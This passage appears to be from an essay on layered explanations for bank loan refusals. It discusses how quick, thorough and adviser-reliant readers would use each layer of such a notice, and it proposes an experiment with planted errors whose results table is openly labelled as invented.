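A reader who decides quickly may read only the first two paragraphs. If he doesn't have a car loan, he will know enough by then to call the bank. The request to check the figures comes before the advice on reapplying because otherwise he might ask for a shorter term without questioning the debt.

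The man would still miss a mistake that appears only in the second layer. Suppose the bank had recorded a rural house as urban. In the study, a rural property would have got him the loan, so this mistake alone would have caused the refusal. The bank could avoid the problem by putting any fact in the first layer if correcting it might reverse the decision, though this would make the layer longer.

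A thorough searcher opens every layer of the explanation. He finds the name of the car loan company, asks why being unmarried counted against him and, if his income is irregular, notices the 40 percent error rate. He may also keep looking for evidence past the deadline, so the first layer includes a note that he doesn't need proof yet.

Someone who relies on advisers may read only the first sentence of the notice before handing it to his brother-in-law. He needs all three layers in one document that he can pass on, because if they were in a chatbot or behind a password, his adviser would have only what he remembered. A professional adviser could use the third layer better than he could, and might notice that many unmarried clients have received the same refusal. The first layer also mentions the advice service, because his brother-in-law might just tell him that such refusals are normal for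 banks.

### Testing the notice with planted errors

These are guesses about how people would behave, and a bank or regulator could test them. Researchers would collect facts about people's finances and, some weeks later, use those facts in a notice to each person about an imaginary loan application, so that people could recognise a debt that wasn't theirs, as real applicants could. Half of the notices would contain one error, such as a false debt in the first layer, the wrong type of property in the second, or a misapplied rule in the third. The researchers would randomly assign people to a short fixed notice, a notice fitted to their style, or the layered notice. They would pay a bonus for each well-founded challenge and charge a small amount for every challenge, to represent the effort of complaining.

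The researchers would record which layers of the explanation people opened, how satisfied they were and whether they filed a challenge that identified the error. At the end, they would ask everyone if they had noticed a mistake. If many people noticed one but didn't challenge it, the bank would need a simpler complaints procedure more than a better explanation. Challenges to the error-free notices would show how many unfounded complaints each design produces.

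The researchers should report the results separately for each style, using questionnaires and a record of how much of an earlier explanation each person read. The invented results below show why.

| | Quick deciders: satisfied | Quick deciders: challenged the error | Thorough searchers: satisfied | Thorough searchers: challenged the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted notice | 85% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
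| Layered notice | 75% | 35% | 75% | 50% |

A bank that looked only at satisfaction would choose the fitted notice. With equal numbers of each style, 42.5 percent of people given the layered notice challenge the error, compared with 30 percent of those given the fitted one. The whole difference comes from the quick deciders. A study would need about 40 quick deciders per notice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the table. If the true figures were 35 and 25 percent, it would need about 330 per notice.

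A bank can't plant errors in real applications, but it can send each applicant one of two versions of the notice at random and have staff recheck a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants complain. If it rechecked only the refusals that people challenged, it wouldn't learn how many mistakes applicants had missed.
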